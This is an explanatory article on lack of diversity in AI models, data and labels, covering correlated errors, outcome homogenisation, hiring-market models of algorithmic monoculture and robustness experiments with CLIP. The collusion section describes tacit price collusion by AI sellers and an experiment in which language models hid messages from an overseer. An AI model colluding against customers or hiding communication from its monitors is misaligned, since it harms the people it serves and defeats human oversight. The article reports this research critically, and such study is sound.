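# Lack of diversity in AI models, labels and training data as a cause of fragility and collusion

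## What lack of diversity means and why it is feared

Developers build modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems by training a model on a large body of text, images or records, adjusting the numbers inside it until its outputs fit that material. Companies then use the model in products such as chatbots, tools that sort job applications and programs that set prices. Products from different firms can still have much in common, because the firms may have licensed the same model, trained on much the same text, or taught their models from answers that the same people gave under the same instructions. Critics call this a lack of diversity. They say it makes systems fragile, makes them fail together, and makes it easier for them to collude against the people who deal with them. These are separate claims, and evidence for one often does not support another.

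### Models, data and labels

Lack of diversity is easiest to see in models. A monoculture exists when many decisions of one type depend on the same model or component. When different decision-makers use different models, the arrangement is usually called a polyculture. The shared component is often a foundation model, which Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) defined in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* as any model trained on broad data that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. A bank and a hospital might each train the same foundation model further on their own records. The two systems do different jobs, but a flaw in the foundation model can appear in both.

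Different models can share the same training data. Two developers may each train a model from scratch on the same few billion web pages. If those pages repeat a false claim or contain very little of some dialect, both models are likely to repeat the claim or handle the dialect poorly. Narrow data is also a problem for a single model, because the model learns little about situations that its examples don't cover.

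Labels are the answers attached to training examples, such as the word "toxic" attached to an online comment. People often disagree about them. If three of five annotators call a comment toxic and the developer keeps only the majority answer, the model learns the same thing as if all five had agreed. A soft label would keep the 60/40 split. But labels can also lack diversity because the annotators were too alike, and then a soft label doesn't help because there was no disagreement to record.

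### What critics fear

Fragility concerns one system at a time. A model trained on X-rays from one hospital may do badly on images from another hospital's scanner. Researchers call this difference between training and use distribution shift. The model's fragility depends on how narrow its own data and labels were, not on whether other hospitals use the same model.

The worry is that AI systems, even ones that are excellent individually, will have correlated errors, meaning that they make mistakes on the same cases more often than they would if their errors were independent. For the people affected, this can become outcome homogenisation, where every employer or lender rejects the same applicant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how a fault in one widely used model can spread to every application in healthcare, finance or education that depends on it. *Market Concentration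 Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) adds the risk of deliberate attacks such as data poisoning, where someone plants harmful examples in the training data.

Collusion has no universal definition, but the word generally refers to secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, 2025). Economists also speak of tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level without communicating or agreeing to do so. In pricing experiments, simple software has done this.

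Models can make correlated decisions without colluding. Hammond and colleagues say that correlated decisions are necessary for agents to work together but not sufficient, since the correlation can also come from a common cause. Two petrol stations that raise their prices on the same morning may both be passing on a rise in the wholesale price. Two lending models that learned from the same records may both refuse the same applicant, though neither responds to the other and neither lender gains from the other's refusal. To show collusion, a researcher also has to show, for instance, that each seller keeps its price high because a rival would respond to a price cut by cutting its own price.

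There are, however, two serious arguments that sameness makes collusion easier. The first comes from decision theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Some philosophers hold that a player facing a near-copy of itself should cooperate, because the copy will probably make the same choice. Hammond and colleagues discuss this reasoning as a way for AI agents to avoid conflict. But two sellers running the same model could use it equally well to collude, and their customers would pay higher prices.

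The other argument concerns hidden messages. Hammond and colleagues report an experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which one language model had to hide a message in harmless-looking text that a second model could decode without an equally capable overseer noticing. GPT-4 managed this 26% of the time, GPT-3.5 18% and the older GPT-2 not at all. Success rates rose significantly when the two models shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. Common training data could supply such knowledge, but an overseer trained on the same data would have it too. The researchers also told the model to hide the message, so the experiment doesn't show whether models would do this unprompted.

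### Three models and a vote

The cost of shared errors is a matter of arithmetic. Take three models that each answer a yes-or-no question and are each wrong on 10% of cases, and let the majority decide. (Several models whose outputs feed one decision are called an ensemble.) If the errors are independent, so that one model's mistake on a case tells you nothing about the other two, the vote goes wrong only when two or three of them err at once:

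- exactly two wrong: 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027
- all three wrong: 0.1³ = 0.001

The vote is therefore wrong 2.8% of the time. If the three models are identical, it is wrong 10% of the time, the same as one model alone.

Now suppose there is no vote, and 1,000 people who all qualify for a loan apply to three lenders. Each lender's model wrongly refuses 10% of them.

| Wrong refusals per person | People, if errors are independent | People, if the models are identical |
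|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 900 |
| One | 243 | 0 |
| Two | 27 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 100 |

Both columns contain 300 wrong refusals, and a lender who audits only its own model finds the same 10% rate of wrong refusals either way. With identical models, fewer people are wrongly refused at least once (100 instead of 271), but 100 people instead of one are wrongly refused by every lender. Whether that is worse overall depends on how much worse it is to be refused everywhere than to be refused once. For someone who needs a single loan, it is much worse. Formal models of hiring extend this reasoning to employers who compete for the same candidates.

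Real systems fall between the two columns, which makes them harder to reason about. Suppose that on a random half of cases the three models act as copies of one another, while on the other half their errors are independent. The vote is then wrong 6.4% of the time. Suppose instead that the models are unrelated, but that a tenth of the cases are hard (a blurred photograph, for example), and that each model gets 55% of the hard cases and 5% of the rest wrong. Each model is still wrong 10% of the time overall, and the vote is again wrong 6.4% of the time.

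So a disappointing result from a vote among models is not enough alone to show that the models have a common origin. Anyone who claims that models fail together because of what they share has to state a baseline, which is the rate at which unrelated models would agree on the same cases. Measurements of agreement between language models depend on which baseline is chosen.

### From crops to foundation models

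The word monoculture comes from farming. A farmer who plants one variety across a whole field gets a uniform crop that is cheap to sow and harvest, but a disease that can kill one plant could kill them all. Computer security researchers borrowed the argument. After the Morris worm spread across the early internet in 1988, the astronomer Clifford Stoll wrote that it infected only a couple of thousand computers because it could strike only those running the Berkeley Unix operating system. He thought the worm would have disabled all fifty thousand computers on the network if they had all run that system.

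*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that the dominance of Microsoft's products was itself a security risk. According to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), Daniel Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting company @Stake after co-writing the report. When Microsoft announced in March 2006 that it would add what eWeek called code-scrambling diversity to Windows Vista, Geer felt a sense of "total vindication". Such techniques arrange a program differently in each machine's memory, so an attack that works on one copy may fail on the next.

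That seems too strong. The announcement suggests that Microsoft saw value in variation, but it does not show that a market with more operating systems would have been safer. A monoculture also has security advantages, because a large group of users finds bugs sooner and one fix works for everyone. Microsoft's remedy was also to vary the copies of its own operating system, which did not change its monopoly.

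Bommasani and colleagues applied the argument to AI, whose history they describe as a series of steps towards uniformity. Machine learning let a single learning algorithm serve many applications. From around 2010, deep learning let a single model architecture serve many applications, and with foundation models a single model now can. By 2021, they write, developers adapted almost all of the best language-processing systems from a handful of models such as BERT, RoBERTa, BART and T5. They grant that this has large benefits, since an improvement to the common model quickly reaches everything built on it, and fields with little data of their own stand to gain most. But they conclude that "aggressive homogenization through these models is risky business", because everything built on the common model can also inherit its flaws. Developers do not know in advance what those flaws are, because a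 foundation model's abilities emerge from training instead of explicit design.

"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" says in one place that all adapted models inherit the defects of the foundation model, and in another that AI systems "might" inherit its biases. The cautious wording is better, because adapted models are less alike than two potato plants of one clone or two copies of one operating system, which share nearly everything. Two adapted models share a starting point, and further training may remove a flaw, leave it alone or make it worse. Only experiments can settle which. The farming analogy also doesn't help explain collusion, since blighted plants do not profit from each other's failure.

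### Why systems become alike

The most obvious cause is the cost of training a leading model. Hammond and colleagues point out that only well-resourced organisations can pay it, so there are few such models. A developer that has paid for one then needs many customers. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) treats sharing as endemic because the costs make sense only if the same model does a great many jobs. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* goes further and argues that the market for foundation models inherently tends towards concentration, so market forces cannot adequately deal with the resulting risks.

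The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise describes a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, underlying applications that reach billions of users. It puts the American share of notable models developed in 2024 at 64.5% and the Chinese share at 24.2%, though these figures don't measure how similar the models are. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that newcomers such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had recently produced state-of-the-art models more cheaply, complicate the argument from cost. If training gets cheaper, there may be more foundation models to choose from.

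More models may not mean more variety, because the other causes would remain. The data sets behind different foundation models overlap heavily. Models may also be trained on text that other models generated, which Hammond and colleagues list as something that could make correlated failures worse. This can happen by accident when a developer collects web pages that a chatbot produced, or on purpose when a developer uses a stronger model's answers as training examples for a weaker one. In either case, one model's tendencies and mistakes can pass to another that shares none of its code.

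Labels can converge too. A labelling firm that works for several developers brings the same workers and habits to each. Written guidelines have a similar effect even across firms, because annotators have to apply the given definition of a toxic comment or a helpful answer when they privately disagree with it. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strong this effect is, since developers seldom publish who labelled their data or what instructions they gave.

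Some of the similarity may have no such traceable source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions "model convergence", in which separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways and may therefore share vulnerabilities.

### Centralised AI and the call for plurality

Some critics think the main problem is the small number of developers, regardless of how similar their models are. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) criticise "actually existing AI", a programme committed to competing with human abilities, building systems that work autonomously and, as a practical consequence, centralising capital and decisions in the hands of a few engineers. They cite Microsoft's investment of $1 billion in a single year, through OpenAI, to develop the language model GPT-3 with a staff of about 150. They infer that this must be among the largest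 investments that so small a group has ever directed alone, and they compare it with Soviet planning.

The argument depends largely on the comparison with central planning. On this view, central planners failed because they could not take in what people on the ground knew, and so pursued narrow targets with disastrous results. By the same reasoning, centralised AI would probably go wrong in the same way and build in its designers' values at the expense of everyone else's.

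They propose replacing it with "digital plurality", a mixture of approaches that share three principles: technology should complement people instead of replacing them, people should help set its goals as well as reach them, and different approaches should be able to build on one another. In practice, this would include giving communities collective agency over models built from their data and a share of any commercial benefit. They cite Wikipedia and Taiwan's online platforms for public deliberation as existing examples. They decline to name one correct alternative because that would repeat the centralising mistake, and they accept that scale and even homogenisation may have a role.

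The essay discusses sameness chiefly among people, describing AI's growth as concentrated in a "small and homogenous group of technologists, engineers, and researchers". It also warns of "brittle technology", but blames this on the goal of matching human performance. It does not argue that similar models fail on the same cases, or that AI systems collude. Plural development would not automatically prevent either problem, because many independent communities could adapt one foundation model and inherit the same flaw. Models from a single large company could also err on different cases if the company deliberately trained them to.

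The paper presents individual projects as having delivered value, but acknowledges that it has no empirical measure of what the pluralist approaches have achieved collectively. It responds that existing policy and research programmes do not try to measure this kind of value.

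## Mathematical models of a shared algorithm

Researchers who study hiring have a simple way to measure the effect of variety, which is the quality of the people hired. They have used this measure to study what happens when employers stop judging candidates separately and all rely on one algorithm. Their models are far simpler than any labour market, but they let researchers vary the amount of sharing while holding everything else fixed, which real employers almost never do.

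### Two firms and one better ranking

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) starts with two firms that each want to hire one person from the same list of candidates. Each candidate has a true value, the same to both firms, but neither firm can see it. Each firm instead uses a ranking with random errors, produced either by its own recruiter or by an algorithm that a vendor offers to both firms. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking with the same errors, whereas the two recruiters' errors are independent. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest candidate on its ranking who is still available.

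As an illustration, suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0. Let the probability of a ranking be proportional to q^d, where d is the number of pairs that it puts in the wrong order and q lies between 0 and 1. (Statisticians call this the Mallows model.) A smaller q means a more accurate ranking. Let q be 0.5 for each firm's own ranking and 0.46 for the shared one. The best candidate then comes top 57% of the time on a firm's own ranking and 60% of the time on the shared one. The average value of the person a firm hires depends on what its rival does:

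| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the shared ranking whatever the other does. But when both use it, the total value of their hires is 2.472, lower than the 2.483 they would have got if both had kept their own rankings.

The loss comes entirely from the second hire. With separate rankings, the first hire is worth 1.429 on average and the second 1.054. The shared ranking raises the first to 1.472 but lowers the second to exactly 1, which is the average value of the runner-up on a Mallows ranking of three evenly spaced candidates, however accurate the ranking is. A second firm with its own ranking reassesses the two remaining candidates and sometimes finds that the first firm passed over the best one, whereas a second firm with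 the shared ranking repeats the mistake.

Neither firm has a reason to return to its own ranking. The total is highest, at 2.506, when only one firm uses the shared ranking, but the other firm then gains 0.007 by adopting it too. Its rival loses 0.041, which the adopter can ignore. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can lengthen every driver's journey.

When the firms' own rankings have q = 0.5, the illustration works only if the shared ranking's q is in a narrow range, from about 0.450 to 0.468. Using a more accurate shared ranking raises the total, and if the shared ranking is less accurate, a firm whose rival uses it does better to keep its own ranking.

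Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such a range exists, however accurate the recruiters are, if two conditions hold. The first is that when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either is worth more, on average, than the runner-up on the same ranking, which makes a second opinion useful. The second is that a firm hiring after another does better when the earlier firm used a less accurate ranking, because better candidates are left.

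The proof starts with a shared ranking exactly as accurate as the recruiters' rankings and gradually improves it. At first, a firm whose rival uses the shared ranking prefers its own recruiter's ranking. At some point it becomes indifferent, so when both firms use the shared ranking, each earns exactly what it would earn by switching to its own recruiter. This is less than each would earn if both used recruiters, because a rival that uses the shared ranking is a tougher competitor than one that uses a recruiter. If the shared ranking then improves very slightly, both firms adopt it, even though their total earnings are still lower than with recruiters.

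Mallows rankings always meet the two conditions, but other kinds of ranking may not. The Plackett–Luce model builds a ranking by drawing candidates one at a time, with better candidates likely to be drawn earlier. In this model, the next name on the shared list is statistically equivalent to the top pick from a new ranking of the remaining candidates. Sharing then makes no difference, and every firm should use the most accurate ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found a case, with 15 candidates and occasional very large errors, in which the second firm would rather copy its rival's ranking than consult an equally accurate independent one. Whether independence helps therefore depends on how recruiters and algorithms actually err, which can't be learned from the model.

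### How much sharing can cost

The loss in the illustration is less than 0.5%. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example with a loss of about 4%, and another with three firms in which each firm's average hire is worth 0.551 instead of 0.552. They also point out that some candidates may be worth less than their wages. Sharing an algorithm can then turn a positive total into a negative one, so there is no general limit on the percentage loss.

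Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that when every firm has chosen the ranking that suits it best given the others' choices, the total value of the candidates hired is at least half of the best total that any choice of rankings could produce. The result holds for any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private rankings, provided no candidate has negative value.

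The proof compares the best arrangement with the one the firms settle on. When a firm's turn to hire comes, the person it would hire in the best arrangement has either already gone to an earlier firm or is still available. If the people who have already gone account for at least half of the best total, the firms together have hired at least that much value. Otherwise, the people still available account for more than half, and each firm whose person is available could obtain that person's value by switching to the ranking it uses in the best arrangement. Since no firm wants to switch, the firms must already be earning at least that much.

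The guarantee requires that, with the positions of all other candidates held fixed, a ranking is at least as likely to put the better of two candidates above the worse as the reverse. Most standard models of ranking meet this condition, but an algorithm that regularly ranks able members of one group below weaker candidates from another may not. The guarantee weakens as violations of the condition get worse, and if nothing limits the violations, the loss can be arbitrarily large.

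Kleinberg and colleagues' conclusion that monoculture is close to optimal seems too generous, because their guarantee is only that firms reach at least half of the best achievable total. That is a worst case, though, and in the illustration the best total is only 1.4% higher than the one the firms reach. A more serious limitation is that the comparison covers only the rankings that firms can still choose. If employers dismiss their recruiters and lose the ability to judge candidates for themselves, the best achievable total also falls, so the firms' total could be close to it even as hiring got worse.

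### Many firms and a fixed number of jobs

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a large market in which applicants also choose among firms. There are fewer jobs than applicants. All firms prefer applicants with higher true values, but each firm sees only a score, which is the true value plus a random error. Under monoculture an applicant has the same error, and so the same score, at every firm, while under polyculture the errors are independent across firms. Applicants' preferences among firms are random. The market settles into a stable matching, in which no applicant and firm would both prefer each other to what they have. Because the firms are symmetric, they all make offers to everyone who scores above the same cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best.

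With a shared score, an applicant gets a job if that score clears the cutoff, whereas with separate scores (polyculture) only the applicant's best score has to clear it. The same cutoff would therefore produce more successful applicants than jobs under polyculture, so the cutoff has to be higher. With 1,000 applicants and 500 jobs, 500 applicants don't get a job in either case.

What changes is who they are. Take settings that Peng and Garg used in simulations: true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, errors spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, 25 firms, and jobs for half the applicants. With a very large number of applicants, the cutoff works out at 0.50 for a shared score and 0.96 for separate scores, which gives these chances:

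| Applicant's true value | Shared score: any job | Separate scores: any job | Separate scores: first-choice job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% | 4% |
| 0.75 | 75% | over 99% | 29% |
| 0.90 | 90% | over 99% | 44% |

Everyone who gets a job under the shared score gets it at their favourite firm, because an offer from one firm means an offer from all. Applicants as a whole therefore do better under monoculture, measured by how much they like the firm that hires them. Firms do worse, since they hire some weak applicants and miss some strong ones. Weak applicants gain from sharing. For an applicant at 0.75, sharing more than doubles the chance of a first-choice job but brings a one-in-four risk of having no job. Which system is better for that person depends on how much worse unemployment is than a second-choice job.

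Peng and Garg proved that, as the number of firms grows, separate scores come to select only the most able applicants, even if each score is much less accurate than the shared one. With many scores, each applicant's luckiest error is about the same size, so the remaining differences between applicants' best scores come from ability. The result fails if very large errors are too common. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) report in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that Peng and Garg later showed that, with such errors, selection by separate scores tends towards a lottery in which ability makes no difference.

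Polyculture also favors people who can afford to apply more often. A tenth application gives someone another chance at a job if employers score applicants separately, but it doesn't improve their chances if employers share a score. Peng and Garg note that American students who sent 15 or more college applications through the Common App in 2021–22 were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. In their simulations, when some people applied more than others, the quality of those selected fell more under polyculture than under monoculture.

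### Does a shared algorithm exclude more people?

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, make the moral case against sharing an algorithm. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is acting arbitrarily, meaning that the rule doesn't serve the employer's own aims. Creel and Hellman deny that this alone wrongs the people turned away, because nobody has a general right to a sensible decision from a particular firm. When a thousand managers have different quirks, a rejected candidate can try elsewhere. If one algorithm replaces them all, its quirks apply everywhere, and a person rejected because of them may lose access to much of a sector. An exclusion that broad needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule can't provide. The usual fairness tests don't catch the problem, since an algorithm can have equal error rates for men and women and still misjudge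 the same individuals every time.

Hedden and Raghavan (Raghavan also co-developed the 2021 model) reply that monoculture excludes no more people than polyculture when the number of jobs is fixed. Suppose that two firms take turns to hire one candidate each from a pool of three, and that we know nothing about their algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely. A shared algorithm can produce six rankings, and a given candidate is left without a job in the two that put them last. Two separate algorithms can produce 36 pairs of rankings, and the candidate is left without a job in 12. The chance of being left out is therefore one in three in both cases. Polyculture can exclude even a candidate whom every firm ranks second, because each firm may hire a different favourite.

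This is correct, and the earlier example of three lenders assumed that they had enough money for every borrower they approved. Independent models left fewer people without a loan only because the lenders served 99 more. If they had only had enough for 900 borrowers, 100 people would have gone without in both cases.

It is less clear how far the reply extends beyond hiring. Hedden and Raghavan think that lending and college admissions are roughly similar. Colleges have a fixed number of places, but a lender that finds another good borrower may be able to raise more money. Some decisions have no quota. If two doctors consult different diagnostic models, one may catch a tumour that the other misses, and no other patient loses a diagnosis as a result. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine for future work, and they accept that a shared ranking would exclude more people from something like film awards,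 which can all go to the same actor.

Hedden and Raghavan also consider whether a shared algorithm is more likely to shut out a whole social group. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the bottom, a shared one will certainly shut out a group, while a mixture may not. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one can't exclude an entire group, while a mixture still could by accident. They say that neither assumption is obviously more realistic. But such an accident is very unlikely: with 100 candidates, 90 jobs and random rankings, the chance that a particular group of ten people takes all ten losing places is about one in 17 trillion. The risk depends more on how biased the algorithms are and whether they share the bias, which Peng and Garg say their results don't address. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that discrimination may be easier to detect and correct when every outcome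 comes from one algorithm.

Hedden and Raghavan argue that polyculture need not be fairer than a fixed shared ranking, even if it gives everyone a chance where the ranking settles the outcome in advance. If two people's merits called for chances of 90% and 10%, giving the job to the stronger candidate for certain would be closer to those chances than tossing a coin. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that polyculture would spread jobs more evenly over time. If separate algorithms are more accurate together, they may select the same people more consistently, and so leave the same people out year after year.

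But this last argument treats all exclusion alike. When the number of jobs is fixed, monoculture can't leave more people out, but it can leave out more people who would do the job well. An accurate polyculture repeatedly excludes the people least suited to the work, whereas a shared algorithm also excludes some good candidates because every firm repeats the same error. This is much closer to Creel and Hellman's complaint, which is about exclusion without a good reason. In the two-firm illustration, one person is always left over, and that person is the best candidate 12.7% of the time with the shared ranking and 11.6% with separate ones. In the larger market, the applicant at 0.75 faces a 25% risk of exclusion under the shared algorithm, compared with almost none under polyculture.

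### Being considered by a human

Creel develops the objection further in an unpublished manuscript, discussed by Hedden and Raghavan, on algorithms that decide which applications a human recruiter will read. She holds that a candidate has had a chance at a job only if the algorithm's score guarantees that a human will consider the application. Her argument draws on contractualism, the theory that a system is wrong if the people under it could reasonably reject it. She argues that candidates shut out by a shared screening algorithm could reasonably reject it if some cheap alternative would shut out fewer people.

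Sharing a screening algorithm reduces the number of people recruiters consider, even if the number hired is fixed. Suppose that ten firms each receive the same 1,000 applications and can read 50. If they share an algorithm, recruiters at all ten firms read the same 50 people's applications. If the firms' algorithms were unrelated, about 400 different people would have their application read by a recruiter at one or more firms.

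Hedden and Raghavan respond that consideration is usually worth little to someone who doesn't get the job. They compare screening to a sports season, in which a team that misses the playoffs still had a chance of the title at the start. They allow that candidates may gain confidence or interview practice, and that consideration might be good in itself, which would be a reason to spread it more evenly. The sports analogy works best when the screen measures something like performance. A team misses the playoffs because it lost matches, but an arbitrary screen may reject people for something unrelated to the work that they could not have known to change.

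Hedden and Raghavan then consider hiring without any humans, because if the most extreme monoculture is fairly harmless, milder forms probably are too. That inference doesn't work against Creel, because a fully automated market has no human consideration to distribute, so the harm she describes cannot appear in it. Human readers may also change who gets hired, because they can notice something the algorithm missed. When every firm uses the same screen, 950 people lose that chance at every firm.

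### Pooling information in one ensemble

Hedden and Raghavan find an objection about information more persuasive. Many independent evaluations of a candidate together contain more information than one algorithm's single estimate. They add that learning may stop under a monoculture. In their model, people repeatedly choose between two options and always pick the one with the better record so far. If the option that is actually better has an unlucky start, people may never try it again. Everyone sees the same record under monoculture, while separate groups keep their own under polyculture. Suppose that, given the starting data, a single group would settle permanently on the worse option 20% of the time. Three independent groups would then all do so 0.8% of the time. As long as at least one group settled on the better option, an observer who pooled the groups' records would eventually identify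 it, but the other groups would keep choosing the worse option unless someone told them.

Hiring forces some exploration, since ten firms can't all employ the same top candidate. But when Hedden and Raghavan simulated 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates, firms in a polyculture still hired better people and learned more about who the best ones were. Hedden and Raghavan caution that real platforms run deliberate experiments and have users with varied tastes, both of which reduce the problem.

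Their main answer is that a monoculture can use everyone's information if the shared algorithm is an ensemble. In another simulation, they gave 1,000 candidates true values with a standard deviation of 1 and gave each firm's estimates independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. An ordinary monoculture used one such estimate per candidate, and the ensemble used the average of all the firms' estimates. Firms hired the best people with the ensemble, slightly worse people under polyculture, and the worst under the ordinary monoculture. The ensemble beats polyculture because every hiring decision uses all the estimates, whereas under polyculture each firm uses only its own. An average may also be harder to game, since a trick that fools one component changes the average only slightly, while genuine improvement raises every component's score.

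This answers the objection in principle. But the ensemble wins because it contains many independent estimates, and somebody still has to produce them. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that an ensemble might have to reproduce the work of every separate evaluator. One firm might use a personality test and another a candidate's social media posts, and neither may add enough to justify its cost to a central developer. Consulting every hiring manager would defeat the purpose of automating the decision. (Ensembles that people have actually built, and proposals to randomise decisions, are remedies with evidence of their own.)

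Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to help, because a firm that finds new information can hire good people whom the shared algorithm overlooks. Competition sometimes does help, but in the two-firm illustration each firm could use independent information and rationally declines to. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a guarantee that limits the damage from such choices but does not prevent them.

A weakness of the information objection is that it assumes independent errors. Hedden and Raghavan note that recruiters share prejudices, such as favouring attractive candidates, and that algorithms share training data. If m estimates each have error variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the variance of their average error is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m). If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 and are independent, averaging 25 estimates reduces the standard deviation to 0.1. If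 their correlation is 0.25, it stays above 0.25 however many estimates are averaged. Correlation therefore reduces both polyculture's advantage over a single algorithm and the benefit of using an ensemble.

### Different models from the same data

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies when firms that share a dataset can use it to train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same person. The benchmark is a set of models trained on independent samples. If each of t such models has probability q of misjudging a given person, they all misjudge that person with probability q^t.

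Retraining on a single sample may match this if a person's result depends mainly on the random choices made in training, such as the numbers a model starts with. Retraining with new random choices then gives the person something close to a fresh try. Cohen and colleagues proved this for "replicable" learning methods, which will very probably produce the same model from a different sample if the random choices are held fixed. If such a method is usually right about a person, the probability that every retrained model fails on that person shrinks exponentially with the number of models.

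If the error comes from the sample, retraining helps very little. Suppose that 1% of applicants belong to a group whose qualifications look unusual, and that the shared dataset contains 100 people. The dataset has a 37% chance of including nobody from the group. If it does, every model trained on it may reject a qualified member of the group, because the data contains no examples of such people succeeding. Getting that chance below 1% takes 459 people. Cohen and colleagues proved that in the worst case no learning method can avoid this need for extra data, however many models it produces.

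## Experiments that vary training data or labels

Cohen and colleagues proved what a shared dataset can do in the worst case, but not how much narrow data harms an ordinary model. To measure that harm, researchers change the training data or labels, train a model, and test it on cases unlike those it was trained on. These experiments test one system at a time, so they provide evidence about fragility but not about correlated errors.

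### Measuring robustness

A simple measure of a model's fragility is how far its accuracy falls on new data. Image researchers often use ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Another group later built a second test set, ImageNetV2, by closely following ImageNet's procedure. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, by Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), reports that most ImageNet models are about 12 percentage points less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set, although people can do equally well on both.

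The trouble with comparing models on the new test alone is that a model with higher accuracy on ImageNet usually has higher accuracy on ImageNetV2 too. A model that beats its predecessor there may simply be better at recognising objects, and no better at coping with change. Effective robustness, a measure that Fang and colleagues take from earlier work by Taori and colleagues, removes this effect. Researchers first plot the accuracy of many ordinary models on both tests and fit a curve, β, that predicts accuracy on the shifted test from accuracy on the ordinary one. A new model's effective robustness is how far it lies above the curve:

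effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − β(accuracy on the ordinary test)

Suppose that ordinary models with 75% accuracy on ImageNet typically score 63% on ImageNetV2. A new model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNetV2 has an effective robustness of 6 points. If ordinary models with 81% accuracy on ImageNet typically score 69% on ImageNetV2, a second model with those scores has an effective robustness of zero, even though it does as well on ImageNetV2 as the first.

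High effective robustness doesn't make a model useful, so it helps to know the model's accuracy as well. A program that guesses at random among 1,000 classes is right 0.1% of the time on both tests, so its accuracy doesn't fall.

### What made CLIP robust

OpenAI trained CLIP to match 400 million images from the web with their captions. Its accuracy fell by only 6 points on ImageNetV2, half the usual loss, and it also performed unusually well on sketches, artworks and photographs of household objects from odd angles. Years of work on training algorithms had not produced this robustness. CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so Fang and colleagues tried to work out which difference was responsible.

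They cited earlier experiments to show that more images of the same kind couldn't explain why CLIP was above the curve. When other researchers randomly removed part of a training set, the resulting models became less accurate but stayed on the curve.

Fang and colleagues tested what seemed a more promising explanation for CLIP's robustness, its training on captions, which contain far more information than class names. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet images, then trained the same kind of image network on these images with either the captions or ordinary class labels. Both sets of models followed roughly the same trend on most of the shifted tests, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness. Half a million captions may have been too few to teach a model much about language, so they also started some models with the language component of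 OpenAI's finished CLIP, which had already learned from all 400 million captions. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with text its users choose, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog". Fang and colleagues ran more than a hundred experiments with different wordings, including random words around the class name. Some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by reducing accuracy. Mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses would have had the same effect. Fang and colleagues also tested other models that, like CLIP, learn by pulling matching pairs together and pushing unrelated ones apart. These models had little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet.

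Fang and colleagues tested whether the choice of training images could explain the robustness of CLIP-style models. They took about 15 million Flickr images from a collection called YFCC, on which CLIP-style training was known to give robust models. They trained a network on the images alone, without captions. They then taught it ImageNet's classes using only the 1.7 million images whose title or description contained the name of exactly one class. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model that used all the captions. The two models had similar effective robustness, and both were more robust than models trained on ImageNet.

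Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to its "more diverse training distribution". Their experiments are good evidence that the training distribution matters, but don't isolate the effect of its diversity. The researchers didn't measure how varied either collection was, and YFCC could differ from ImageNet in other ways that help on these tests. YFCC and the captioned ImageNet images all came from Flickr, so the two collections differ in which Flickr images they include, not in their source website.

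### Mixing data sources

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested whether combining several data sources makes models more robust, as it should if variety itself helps. They used six public collections of images and text: YFCC, two collections from web pages (LAION and Conceptual Captions), and one each from Reddit, Wikipedia and the stock-photo company Shutterstock. They trained CLIP models on each, usually with no more than 15 million examples.

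No single training source was best on every test. Models trained on Shutterstock images did best on sketches, while those trained on Reddit images had the highest effective robustness on household objects seen from odd angles. Training on Wikipedia's carefully curated images did not necessarily give better results than training on minimally filtered sources.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a model on 7.5 million examples from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION. Its effective robustness was between that of models trained on 15 million examples from either source alone. The same was true when they used all 30 million examples. As they changed the proportions, effective robustness moved smoothly from one source's level to the other's. They conclude that mixing dilutes the robustness of the best source.

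This counts against the simple view that more variety is always better, but the comparison is with the best source for each test, and to choose that source a developer would have to know in advance what kind of change the model will face. Suppose source A gives 10 points of effective robustness on sketches and 2 on household objects, while source B gives 2 and 10. An even mixture might give about 6 on each, which is worse than the right choice but better than the wrong one. That is often a good reason to diversify, though a developer who knows what change to expect does better with the single best source.

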